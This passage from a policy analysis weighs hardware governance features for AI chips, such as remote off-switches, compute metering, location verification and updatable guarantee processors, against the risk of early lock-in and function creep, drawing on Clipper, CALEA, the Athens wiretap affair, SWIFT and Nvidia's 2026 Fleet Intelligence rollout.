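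Keys can also be lost or stolen. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys to Petrie's always-active blocks, the chips would stop permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places. Losing the activation key to a dormant feature would do less harm, because the chips would keep working and governments would only lose the ability to use the feature. Theft is more dangerous, since a thief with enough keys could activate the feature on every chip that accepted them. Petrie suggests different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. Once a feature was active, owners would also need time to renew their licences if the network failed, so he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback.

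Any exchange of messages would be difficult for air-gapped data centres, which have no outside connection for security reasons. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes for each renewal. That seems low for the largest version of his design, because 10,000 blocks with a 128-bit number each would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but the owner would have to be sure that the data contained only random numbers and no secrets from the chip.

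Splitting the activation key achieves little if firmware checks the signatures. Nvidia could approve a version that ignored the governments' signatures, whether by accident, as with the mining limit, or on US orders. Foreign governments would have to trust Nvidia and the United States however many keys they held. To avoid this, designers would have to put the governments' public keys and the signature check into circuits that no update can change. They would then have to decide, before finalizing the design, who holds the keys and how many signatures activation requires.

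## The risk of fixing the wrong design too early

Nobody can correct a permanent circuit after the chip leaves the factory, so a bad decision about keys or signatures would last as long as the chip. Chipmakers might also spend years building a meter or a connection limit into every chip, and developers might then move to a way of training AI that the feature could not detect. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the 50% chance (*q*) in the break-even calculation was only an illustration.

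### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can most easily change a technology while it is new, when they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him. In one of his examples, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars in 1908, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution.

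Applied to AI itself, the dilemma supports building governance features early, because controls are easiest to add before the industry depends on chips that lack them. But the dilemma also applies to the features, since engineers know least about what a feature will have to control while its design is still easy to change.

To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, argues that many people who cite him neglect this advice. He listed long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure among the signs that a technology is hard to correct. New chip circuits have all three. A location check in firmware follows his advice much more closely.

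*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back on forty years of regulation, argues that the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds. Regulators have often controlled new technologies well when the harm came through familiar physical processes. For example, chemists already understand the exhaust from a new engine. But the article's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes AI well. Designers can therefore be more confident about a feature that checks a physical fact, such as where a chip is, than about one that depends on current ideas of what makes a model dangerous.

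### Early designs that missed

The US government developed the Clipper chip, Nvidia's example of a government backdoor, in response to an AT&T device that encrypted phone calls. AT&T announced the device in 1992, and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it. With each call, a Clipper chip would send a locked copy of the call's encryption key. Two agencies each held half of the key that opened the lock, and they would release the halves only to officials with legal authority for a wiretap. In February 1994 the government's standards agency, NIST, published the design as a voluntary standard, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard*, but the cipher stayed secret.

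Later that year Blaze, then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed that users could get the strong encryption while sending the government a useless copy of the key. He thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, and because the store of keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. The government gave up by the end of the decade but formally withdrew the standard only in October 2015, because the cipher "is no longer approved for U.S. government use" (NIST, *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards*, 2015).

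People who want to build early can cite Clipper too, since it was a small crash programme. The standard cites a May 1991 technical report on the cipher, from before AT&T announced its device, so the cipher seems to have been the older part of the design. The flaw Blaze found was in the access mechanism, which the agency had added in a hurry.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on sale from 2015, had far more time and money behind it. SGX set aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that Intel intended to be unreadable even to the computer's owner. The processor could also attest to the code running inside. Researchers broke SGX repeatedly. Ansari lists the attacks Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, which either inferred secrets from side effects of the processor's work or forced errors in its calculations. Foreshadow, published in 2018, exposed the keys that processors used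 for attestation, and Intel had to issue corrected processor code and new keys.

SGX also suited only small programs. Early versions had 128 megabytes of protected memory, while a large AI model can need hundreds of gigabytes. Intel's later system, TDX, protects an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that can run large programs), which Ansari considers more relevant to AI governance. From 2021 Intel left SGX out of new consumer processors but kept it in server chips. Copy protection for 4K Blu-ray films had relied on SGX, so newer PCs could not play the discs. A regulator whose rules relied on SGX in ordinary PCs would have had the same problem.

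Export controls provided the closest thing to a real test of limits on connections between chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with 400-gigabyte-a-second links. A year later the department dropped the bandwidth test and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using methods adapted to the slower links.

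The new test also had a gap. Nvidia's H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models. In April 2025 the government required export licences for the H20 too. Officials could replace the bandwidth test within a year because it existed only in a regulation. If the government had required Nvidia to build the limit into its circuits, correcting it would have taken a new generation of chips, and the old chips would have kept the wrong limit.

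### What could make today's designs obsolete

Of the features now under discussion, location verification seems the least likely to date.

| Development | Metering | Limits on links | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to reinforcement learning and inference | Counts correctly, but the total says less about a model's ability | Much weaker | Little affected |
| Training spread over several sites | Needs totals from many owners | Much weaker | Shows the country, but not which sites work together |
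| Efficiency gains | Fixed thresholds go out of date | Smaller clusters become dangerous | Little affected, but older chips elsewhere matter more |
| New chip architectures | Unit of counting changes | Same number of chips does more work | Little affected |

Developers used to spend most of their training computation on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They now spend much more than before on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much computation as pre-training.

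Much of that computation goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' questions (inference). A meter would count the operations correctly, but its total would not show how many went into improving the model. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Ansari notes that current training thresholds do not count this computation.

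Limits on links between chips would suffer more. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a Commerce Department request for comment, would hold traffic outside an approved pod of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. A pod that generated attempts would need only an occasional fresh copy of the model and would send back little more than text. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so even if the whole pod shared a single link running at 1 gigabyte a second, the copy would arrive in about 17 minutes. In conventional pre-training, by contrast, the chips have to combine their updates every few seconds. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting other large-scale computing, so nobody can yet justify a number to build into circuits.

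Training one model across several sites weakens limits on the links between chips for much the same reason. A location check would not reveal that ten permitted sites were training a model together.

Efficiency gains create a problem for any fixed threshold, because governments have not settled whether it should rise or fall. A threshold meant to catch only the largest models would have to rise about fourfold a year to match the growth of frontier training. A threshold meant to keep everyone below a given level of capability would have to fall threefold a year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. After four years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would have risen to about 2.6 × 10²⁷ under the first policy and fallen to about 1.2 × 10²³ under the second. An engineer who built a permanent number into a chip would be choosing between policies whose thresholds would by then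 differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

Developers can also get around a threshold without better algorithms. Ansari describes a developer who trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its output to train a smaller model to sell. Meters in every chip would record the teacher's training, but a rule that covered only released models would not apply to it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many universities and ordinary companies.

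New chip architectures change what a meter has to count. Recent AI chips can calculate with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but quicker to process, so one operation no longer means a fixed amount of work. The Commerce Department's processing test handles this by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers. Counting clock cycles, as Petrie prefers, avoids this problem, but newer chips do more work in each cycle. A limit on the number of linked chips would also allow more computing power as chips improve. A pod of 256 Nvidia Blackwell B200s, for example, would perform about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations a second as a pod of 256 H100s.

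### Rules that can change after the chip ships

FlexHEG, the design that seals a guarantee processor in an enclosure with the AI chip, is the best-known attempt to avoid these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that would monitor the chip's data and instructions and could also read some of its internal state. It would encrypt and sign whatever left the enclosure, so that guarantee processors in different machines could identify one another and combine their records.

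To check a cap on training, each guarantee processor could count the operations its chip performed for a model and sign the subtotal. The processors would then add up the subtotals without counting anything twice. The developer could give a regulator a signed statement that the total was below the cap, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

The processor could stop there and leave the response to governments, or it could enforce the cap by blocking further training. The power to change its rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of governments acting together, or someone in between. The guarantee processor would block any chip that didn't install a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. A separate mechanism would erase the secret keys if it detected an attempt to open the enclosure, and it could also disable the chip permanently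 by burning fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

If reinforcement learning came to dominate training, governments could load a rule that counted the computation used to generate attempts towards a model's total. They could also loosen the rules, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, to permit work that turned out to be safe. But an update can use only what the processor can measure, and it could not speed up a guarantee processor that was too slow for the connections between newer chips. Nor could an update reveal why somebody was running a computation. For example, an AI system looking for flaws in software does the same calculations whether its owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

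Even the flexible design has already changed. Originally, each device would have checked compliance automatically. Ansari reports that its inventors came to think this "unlikely to be feasible", partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty. The inventors published an interim report in August 2024 and widened the definition of FlexHEG in April 2025. A chipmaker that had committed to the 2024 version would have been building a design that its inventors revised within eight months.

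### What flexibility costs

A processor that accepts new rules gives attackers more ways to attack it. Each block in Petrie's off-switch is tiny and does one job, so engineers could check it thoroughly. A guarantee processor would be a general-purpose computer whose software changed several times a year, and anyone who stole the update keys could change the rules on every chip that accepted those keys. Updates could also introduce flaws by accident. If each update had a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, a chip updated every three months for three years would have an 11% chance of receiving at least one flawed update.

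The design would also need repeated checks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect reviewers to be able to verify existing firmware and logic designs after the fact. But rival governments would have to review the software again at every update, and the review could take longer than the three months between updates. If they failed to agree in time, the chips would stop. For such cases, Aarne and Petrie consider keeping the current rules in force longer or falling back on a baseline set. Petrie and colleagues also warn that adapting the checks to new kinds of AI may be slow and expensive, though AI programming tools might help.

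Rules that governments can rewrite are also easier to abuse, which is why Petrie and colleagues want several major states to approve each change. Rewritable rules are probably not worth these drawbacks for a location check, whose task hardly changes. They make more sense for meters and training limits, which governments will almost certainly need to revise.

### Which parts are likely to last

| Part | Likely useful life | What could make it obsolete |
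|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity and secret key | Long | Theft of the key, or a break in the cryptography |
| Attestation | Long | Same weaknesses as the identity key |
| Secure firmware updates | Long | Theft of the maker's signing key |
| Tamper protection | Medium | Better attacks, or hotter chips |
| Software that recognises AI training | Short | New kinds of model, or deliberate disguise |
| Fixed limits on operations or linked chips | Short | Efficiency gains and faster chips |

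Identity, attestation and secure updates should last because almost any future rule would need them. A regulator who wants to check a location, a licence or a training record must first identify the chip and confirm that its software is genuine. Intel dropped SGX's enclaves from new consumer PCs, but attestation carried over into Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing.

Their cryptography may become outdated sooner, as the Clipper chip's cipher did. Chipmakers could reduce this risk by including two different signature methods from the start, so that a chip could still prove its identity if somebody broke one.

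Software that recognises AI training should stay easy to replace. In one set of experiments that Ansari reports, such software identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work.

For the longer-lasting parts, Petrie and colleagues suggest an open-source guarantee processor that extends open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which already provide a root of trust. Work on this processor could begin before governments agreed on a single limit, and it would still be useful if they later chose a different one.

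### Whether an early standard would block a better one

Ansari warns that weak mechanisms can create a false sense of security and so delay stronger ones. Companies that have paid for a design also have a reason to resist replacing it. Clipper failed, but the flawed standard still drove a sounder product off the market when AT&T recalled the version of its telephone device that had no government access. Blaze adds that the dispute over Clipper preoccupied cryptographers while engineers were laying the foundations of the web.

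However, engineers often learn what a design lacks only by using it. Nvidia's confidential computing protected single H100 GPUs before it worked across several Blackwell GPUs. Petrie and colleagues hope governance features will develop in a similar way. Data-centre operators would first combine existing security features with locks, seals and cameras, and governments might then require this system at sensitive sites. If an incident later persuaded rival governments to cooperate, they could rely on the system temporarily while their experts took sample parts apart and an international body prepared a better design. Early use would reveal flaws and build some trust, although no international inspectors would have watched the factories that made the parts.

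Whether an early standard helps or hinders probably depends on how much of the design it fixes. If the law required a chip to prove its location to within 50 miles, engineers could replace the method whenever they found a better one. If it required a particular circuit or a permanent cap of 10²⁵ FLOPs, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could improve the design. Congress could also give the standard an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to argue for keeping it.

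An expiry date would not remove the chips already sold. At the latest growth rate, chips with a flawed design would still provide about 15% of the world's computing power two years after a better design replaced it in new chips. A domestic regulator could probably tolerate this while owners replaced the old chips. But a government that meant to break a treaty would keep the flawed chips, so the treaty would have to require their owners to hand them over or open them to inspection.

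## Whether tools built in advance get used for other ends

Lawmakers can put an expiry date on a standard in case the design turns out badly, but if the design works well, officials may use it for other purposes. That risk is part of *H*, the expected harm in the break-even calculation, and engineers cannot measure it in a laboratory.

### Why a second use is easier than the first

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more narrowly, as a change that people hardly notice but could reasonably dispute because it alters what the system is for. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that such systems normally develop this way because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. FlexHEG closely fits that description, since its inventors want governments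 to be able to load new rules into it.

Money is much of the reason that tools built for one purpose get used for another. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, imagines a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras only if the police soon erase the tapes and don't use face recognition, and 60% want permanent archives and face recognition. Of the voters who want cameras, 30% think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system would win only 42% of the vote, but the modest system would win 56%, because supporters of the full system would vote for it too. Once the government had bought the cameras, nobody would object to the cost, and the full system would win 60%. The 14% who voted for modest cameras and wanted nothing more would have helped bring about the result they liked least.

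Volokh notes that a different mix of opinions might not produce the slide. The slide also depends on how much of the second system's cost the first has already covered. In his example, 18% of voters object to the full system only because of its cost, and about half of them would have to change their minds to give it a majority. A chip that reports its location already has much of what a firmware licence needs, but almost none of the circuits in Petrie's embedded off-switch, so few people who thought the off-switch too expensive would change their minds. If the chips already had a dormant off-switch, nearly all of those people would, because the circuits would already be in place.

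A first step can also change what the law allows. Volokh suggests that if a state registers guns and later bans them, judges may accept the register as grounds for searching owners' homes. A record that a smuggled chip was in a certain building might likewise support a search warrant. By this reasoning, even a simple chip registry is a first step toward confiscation, since a government has to find chips before it can confiscate them. People who would build governance features early and people who would wait both want registries soon, but an opponent of off-switches has some reason to be wary of registries.

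Weak enforcement can also lead to stricter controls. Some voters would prefer no rule at all, but once a rule exists they would rather see it strictly enforced than widely ignored. If Congress required location checks and smugglers kept evading them, legislators who had never wanted operating licences might vote for them to stop the evasion.

### Wiretaps built in by law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap calls. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and some internet telephone services, although Congress had exempted "information services" from the law. A federal appeals court upheld the extension the next year. Officials carried out this function creep openly and had to defend it in court, whereas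 outsiders have abused interception systems in ways that no court could review beforehand.

Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, supplied Vodafone's Greek network with telephone switches that could copy a call and send the copy to the police. Vodafone had not bought the interception option, but a software upgrade in early 2003 included the copying code, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis in *The Athens Affair*. To lawfully use what was in effect a dormant feature, Vodafone would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for more hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006).

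In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of the switches. It used the copying code to send calls to mobile phones they controlled. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody noticed until 24 January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone removed the software on 8 March, and the prime minister learned of the tapping two days later. A Greek decree on the procedures for lawful interception took effect the same day, about two years after the copying code had entered the network.

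Ericsson's full product would have kept a list of authorised taps for an auditor to compare with the taps running, but Vodafone had not installed that part. The switches also kept their activity logs for only five days. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders, and the Greek communications-privacy authority had fined Vodafone €76 million. Blaze, who found the flaw in the Clipper chip, took the case as evidence that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. Spinellis noted at the time that Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but emphasised logging and procedure.

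The intruders altered software on running switches, which would be harder to do on a chip that accepts only signed firmware. The missing audit tool is a closer parallel to AI chips, because a chipmaker trying to save money on an unused feature could easily leave out the parts that record its use.

American networks had a similar problem twenty years later. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group may have spent months inside systems that handle court-ordered wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). Later that month, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2024) cautioned that nobody had publicly disclosed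 which systems the hackers had targeted.

In November the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement, but did not say that the hackers had used the wiretap equipment to choose their own targets. A foreign intelligence service could still learn from a list of requests alone which of its agents the FBI was watching. A database of chip locations could similarly show a foreign government which sites American officials considered suspicious.

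The government's own computers are targets too. In March 2026, *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) reported a suspected intrusion into a system the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. The FBI later classified what appears to be the same intrusion as a "major incident", according to *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026). Several news outlets reported that officials suspected China.

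The American privacy group EPIC (2025) notes that CALEA prohibits interception without lawful authority, but the prohibition did not keep foreign spies out. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the law also requires companies to secure their networks. It later revoked the ruling by two votes to one, after its new chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that it went beyond what Congress had intended (Jacobs, *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*). In September 2026 senators from both parties proposed a voluntary security framework with independent certification (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). The wiretap function has been mandatory for thirty years, while officials in Washington still disagree about whether companies must secure the networks around it. The same could happen with chips if Congress required a governance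 feature first and left its protection for later.

### Bank messages and truck tolls

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT's American data centre, which held copies of messages between banks in other countries, and searched the records for payments to terrorists. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. The European Parliament rejected one agreement on the data in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July. The revised agreement limits searches to terrorism and has Europol, the EU's police agency, check each American request. In 2011 Europol's data-protection supervisors found that the requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them anyway.

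Governments also used the network itself to enforce sanctions. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022 to comply with EU sanctions. In 2018 the United States restored its own sanctions on Iran over the objections of the EU, which wanted trade with Iran to continue, and SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks. The subpoenas did not cause these disconnections, which resulted from separate decisions. But officials needed no new technology, because the network already existed and most large banks depended on it.

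In Germany, legal limits on a tracking system have held up better. Heavy trucks have paid a motorway toll since January 2005, and most carry a unit that uses satellite signals to work out which roads they take. In 2003, before the system was running, a local court decided that prosecutors could obtain toll data. Parliament responded by banning any use or seizure of the data under other laws. In late 2005 the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, called for police access in serious criminal cases, but parliament kept the ban and repeated it when it rewrote the toll law in 2011.

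Germany's ban on police use of toll data had advantages that a chip law might lack. The toll had a single, well-understood purpose, and parliament acted before the police relied on the data. The officials who wanted access also had to obey German courts. Congress could give a location check a single purpose and set limits early, but a Malaysian data centre would still depend on a foreign legislature to keep those limits.

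### What a chip feature could be turned to

| Possible extension | Feature needed | Has anyone proposed it for AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade leverage | Licensing | Apparently not, so this is speculation |
| Sanctions on allies | Location check with shutdown, or licensing | The mechanism yes, its use against allies apparently not |
| Commercial market segmentation | Metering, licensing or location check | Yes, for gaming GPUs in data centres |
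| Surveillance of users | Attestation, metering or workload checks | Workload checks yes, monitoring of individuals apparently not |

In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20 on condition that the government received 15% of the revenue, according to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. The article compares AI chips to generators, because the manufacturer can't control what the owner uses them for. An electricity company, by contrast, can raise its prices or cut the supply. Operating licences would give a government similar leverage, which it could use in a tariff dispute, for example. The article recommends renting out computing power to keep leverage, which suggests that even some people who oppose selling the chips want lasting control.

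The scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed against smuggling could be used to sanction an ally by changing only the scheme's list of authorised areas. Kellerman worries about this, but he is speculating. There is some precedent for cutting off a partner. In March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing. Access returned within days.

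Market segmentation, selling similar products to different customers at different prices, is the least speculative of the four. Around the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming cards' driver to forbid most use in data centres, where it sells more expensive chips. O'Gara and colleagues' suggested meter would enforce terms like these in hardware. A location check could also let a chipmaker charge different prices in different countries, as film studios did with DVD region codes, though nobody seems to have suggested this. Commercial uses would help pay for the feature but would also give the chipmaker a reason to keep it after its public purpose had ended.

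Surveillance could begin with the companies that own the chips. Kellerman notes that the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Secretary verify the ownership, location and end users of advanced chips, and he can imagine this becoming a database open to American authorities. Separately, the Commerce Department already proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain large models. Metering could make such reports more accurate. To monitor the people who talk to a chatbot, a government would need the content of their conversations, which a meter does not record. A guarantee processor that sees all the data entering and leaving a chip could in principle record that content, unless its design prevented this.

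### Whether haste makes it worse

Legislators can write limits when they have time, as the German parliament did. Laws passed in a crisis have often been much looser. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations, and from 2006 the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013. In 2015, more than 13 years after the act became law, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

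CALEA, however, passed in ordinary times, and its history is hardly reassuring. Whether anyone can define a tool's purpose beforehand seems to matter more. A location check has a definite purpose, but if researchers build a tool to keep options open, before anyone knows its use, legislators would have little to write into a purpose limit.

Flexible designs make this trade-off worse. Suppose that letting governments load new rules raised the chance that an early feature fits the need (*q*) from 0.5 to 0.6, but that the wider range of uses added $1 billion to *H*. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the break-even value would rise from $45 billion to $46 billion, so the flexibility would not have helped.

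The original calculation is unfair to early building in one respect, because it counts *H* only against a government that builds early. A crash programme would also leave a capability behind, so waiting avoids the capability only if the crisis never comes. If a feature built in haste caused $6 billion of harm, twice the illustrative figure, a one-in-five chance of a crisis would add $1.2 billion to the expected cost of waiting and lower the break-even value to $30 billion.

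### Safeguards and their record

A statutory purpose limit works best against officials who answer to the courts that enforce it. Such a limit did little against the Salt Typhoon hackers, and a later legislature can repeal it. But limits may also make the first step easier to pass. Volokh argues that voters who fear a gun ban might accept registration if the constitution protected gun ownership. Opponents of off-switches might similarly accept location checks if there were a strong legal barrier to disabling chips. An ordinary statute would reassure them less than a constitutional right, but a treaty with the buyers' governments might reassure them more than a statute. The SWIFT agreement gave Europeans a formal role in checking American requests, though their checks were weak at first.

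Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, have rarely removed a power quickly. Congress set 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, one of the other two, lasted with changes until March 2020. The deadlines were still useful, because Congress passed surveillance reforms in 2015 just as Section 215 was expiring. With chips, the law could lapse while the circuits stayed in place. A sunset clause would be stronger if it also required the chipmaker to burn a fuse that permanently disabled the feature.

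Splitting keys among several parties has worked for years on the internet's address system. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the system, requires at least three of seven volunteers from around the world to take part when its master signing key is used. Nobody is known to have misused the key since this procedure began in 2010, although a jammed safe delayed one signing ceremony in 2020. In early 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's .ru domain from the system, and ICANN refused. SWIFT, the bank messaging network, disconnected Russian banks within weeks. But SWIFT was complying with EU law, while ICANN had received only a request, so ICANN's refusal is weak evidence that split keys would withstand a government's order. To withstand one, the key-holders for chips would have to answer to different governments.

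Publishing a design lets buyers see what a feature could do, and keeping it secret seems to protect very little. Ericsson marked the manual for its interception system confidential, but Prevelakis and Spinellis found it with a Google search. Spinellis's *A Malfeasant Design for Lawful Interception* faults the system for lacking compartmentalisation, meaning barriers that keep an intruder in one part from reaching the others. Independent reviewers can catch such weaknesses before a product ships if its maker lets them see the design, but they cannot prevent officials from putting a sound design to a new use.

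Limiting the features to reporting, with no ability to disable chips, would rule out mass shutdowns but not other abuses. The interception systems in Athens and the United States, like the subpoenas to SWIFT, gave access only to information. Location reports would therefore need the protections that Vodafone lacked, such as logs kept for months and an independent record of the requests officials had authorised.

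Volokh mentions one safeguard that doesn't depend on later officials' restraint, buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology for the unwanted use. A chipmaker could do something similar by giving the security processor no connection to any circuit that can slow the chip, and by using separate keys for location replies and firmware updates. Some current chips may already have such a connection, since Petrie and colleagues' firmware off-switch relies on existing hardware. If so, the chipmaker would have to remove the connection from the next generation. A government that later wanted an off-switch would have to wait for new chips. CNAS and others who want governments to be able to stop training quickly would have to give up that ability in these chips.

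## What early use in the field has taught

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can report on chips but cannot stop them. During 2026 the company turned it from an optional management tool into one that some customers must run, which makes it the closest thing so far to a field test of a governance feature.

### From dashboard to condition of sale

Nvidia disclosed its GPU monitoring software in December 2025. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its own servers, and the agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud. The software also uses network delay to estimate roughly which country a chip is in. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to hinder smugglers because operators could decline to install it.

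NVIDIA made the service generally available on 11 May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) presented it as a way to spot overheating, failing parts and idle GPUs, and published the agent's source code so that customers could audit it. Lambda and IREN, which rent out GPUs, had tried the service before the release. It is free for owners and operators, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

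On 6 November Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying the purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

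The trigger was an investigation by American and Singaporean authorities into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and was suspected of sending some to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for China. Beijing called the spying allegations unfounded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied the directors. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some chips had been diverted to China.

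Nvidia's first requirement became public eight days after the Times report, and the second came 32 days after it. The company could move that quickly because it had released the software in May and had burned the necessary keys into its chips years earlier. This is good evidence for preparing early, at least for features that need no new circuits. People who favor waiting can point out that customers did not have to use the tool until a scandal, which led to a requirement within days.

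Opponents of these features can cite the same history. Nvidia campaigned against kill switches in 2025, then introduced an optional maintenance tool, and within a year was using it to help enforce export controls.

### Who sees the data

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia learns where the chips are. Jacobs assumed that the company could see when chips were somewhere they were not permitted, since the readings go to its cloud. According to Infobae, Bloomberg reported that the tool does not by default make customers share locations with Nvidia or the American government. An Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted data would ask the users directly.

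If that arrangement still holds, the November requirement creates records that an auditor can request from a company already under suspicion, but nobody monitors whether chips stop reporting. Nvidia has not said whether it will start doing so.

### Coverage and penalties

Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 GPUs, a tiny fraction of those in use. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson as saying in October that there were "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". The tool covers about 0.5% of those GPUs if there are 20 million, and about 0.25% if there are 40 million.

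The proportion among neoclouds outside the United States is probably higher, because the total includes American data centres that face no requirement. But nobody has published how many GPUs those neoclouds own. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler, to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. At $30,000 per GPU, that would buy at most about 150,000 GPUs, and fewer after paying for the rest of the servers. Megaspeed alone may have bought as many GPUs as the tool covered worldwide.

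The rules are also unfinished. Infobae notes that Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Presumably Nvidia could stop supplying it. That would matter to a company that wants next year's chips, but not to a shell company that plans to buy one shipment and disappear. Second-hand buyers may have no contract with Nvidia.

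The tool also gives weaker evidence of location for older chips. It cannot attest an H100, so it is harder to be sure which chip is replying.

### What timing can prove

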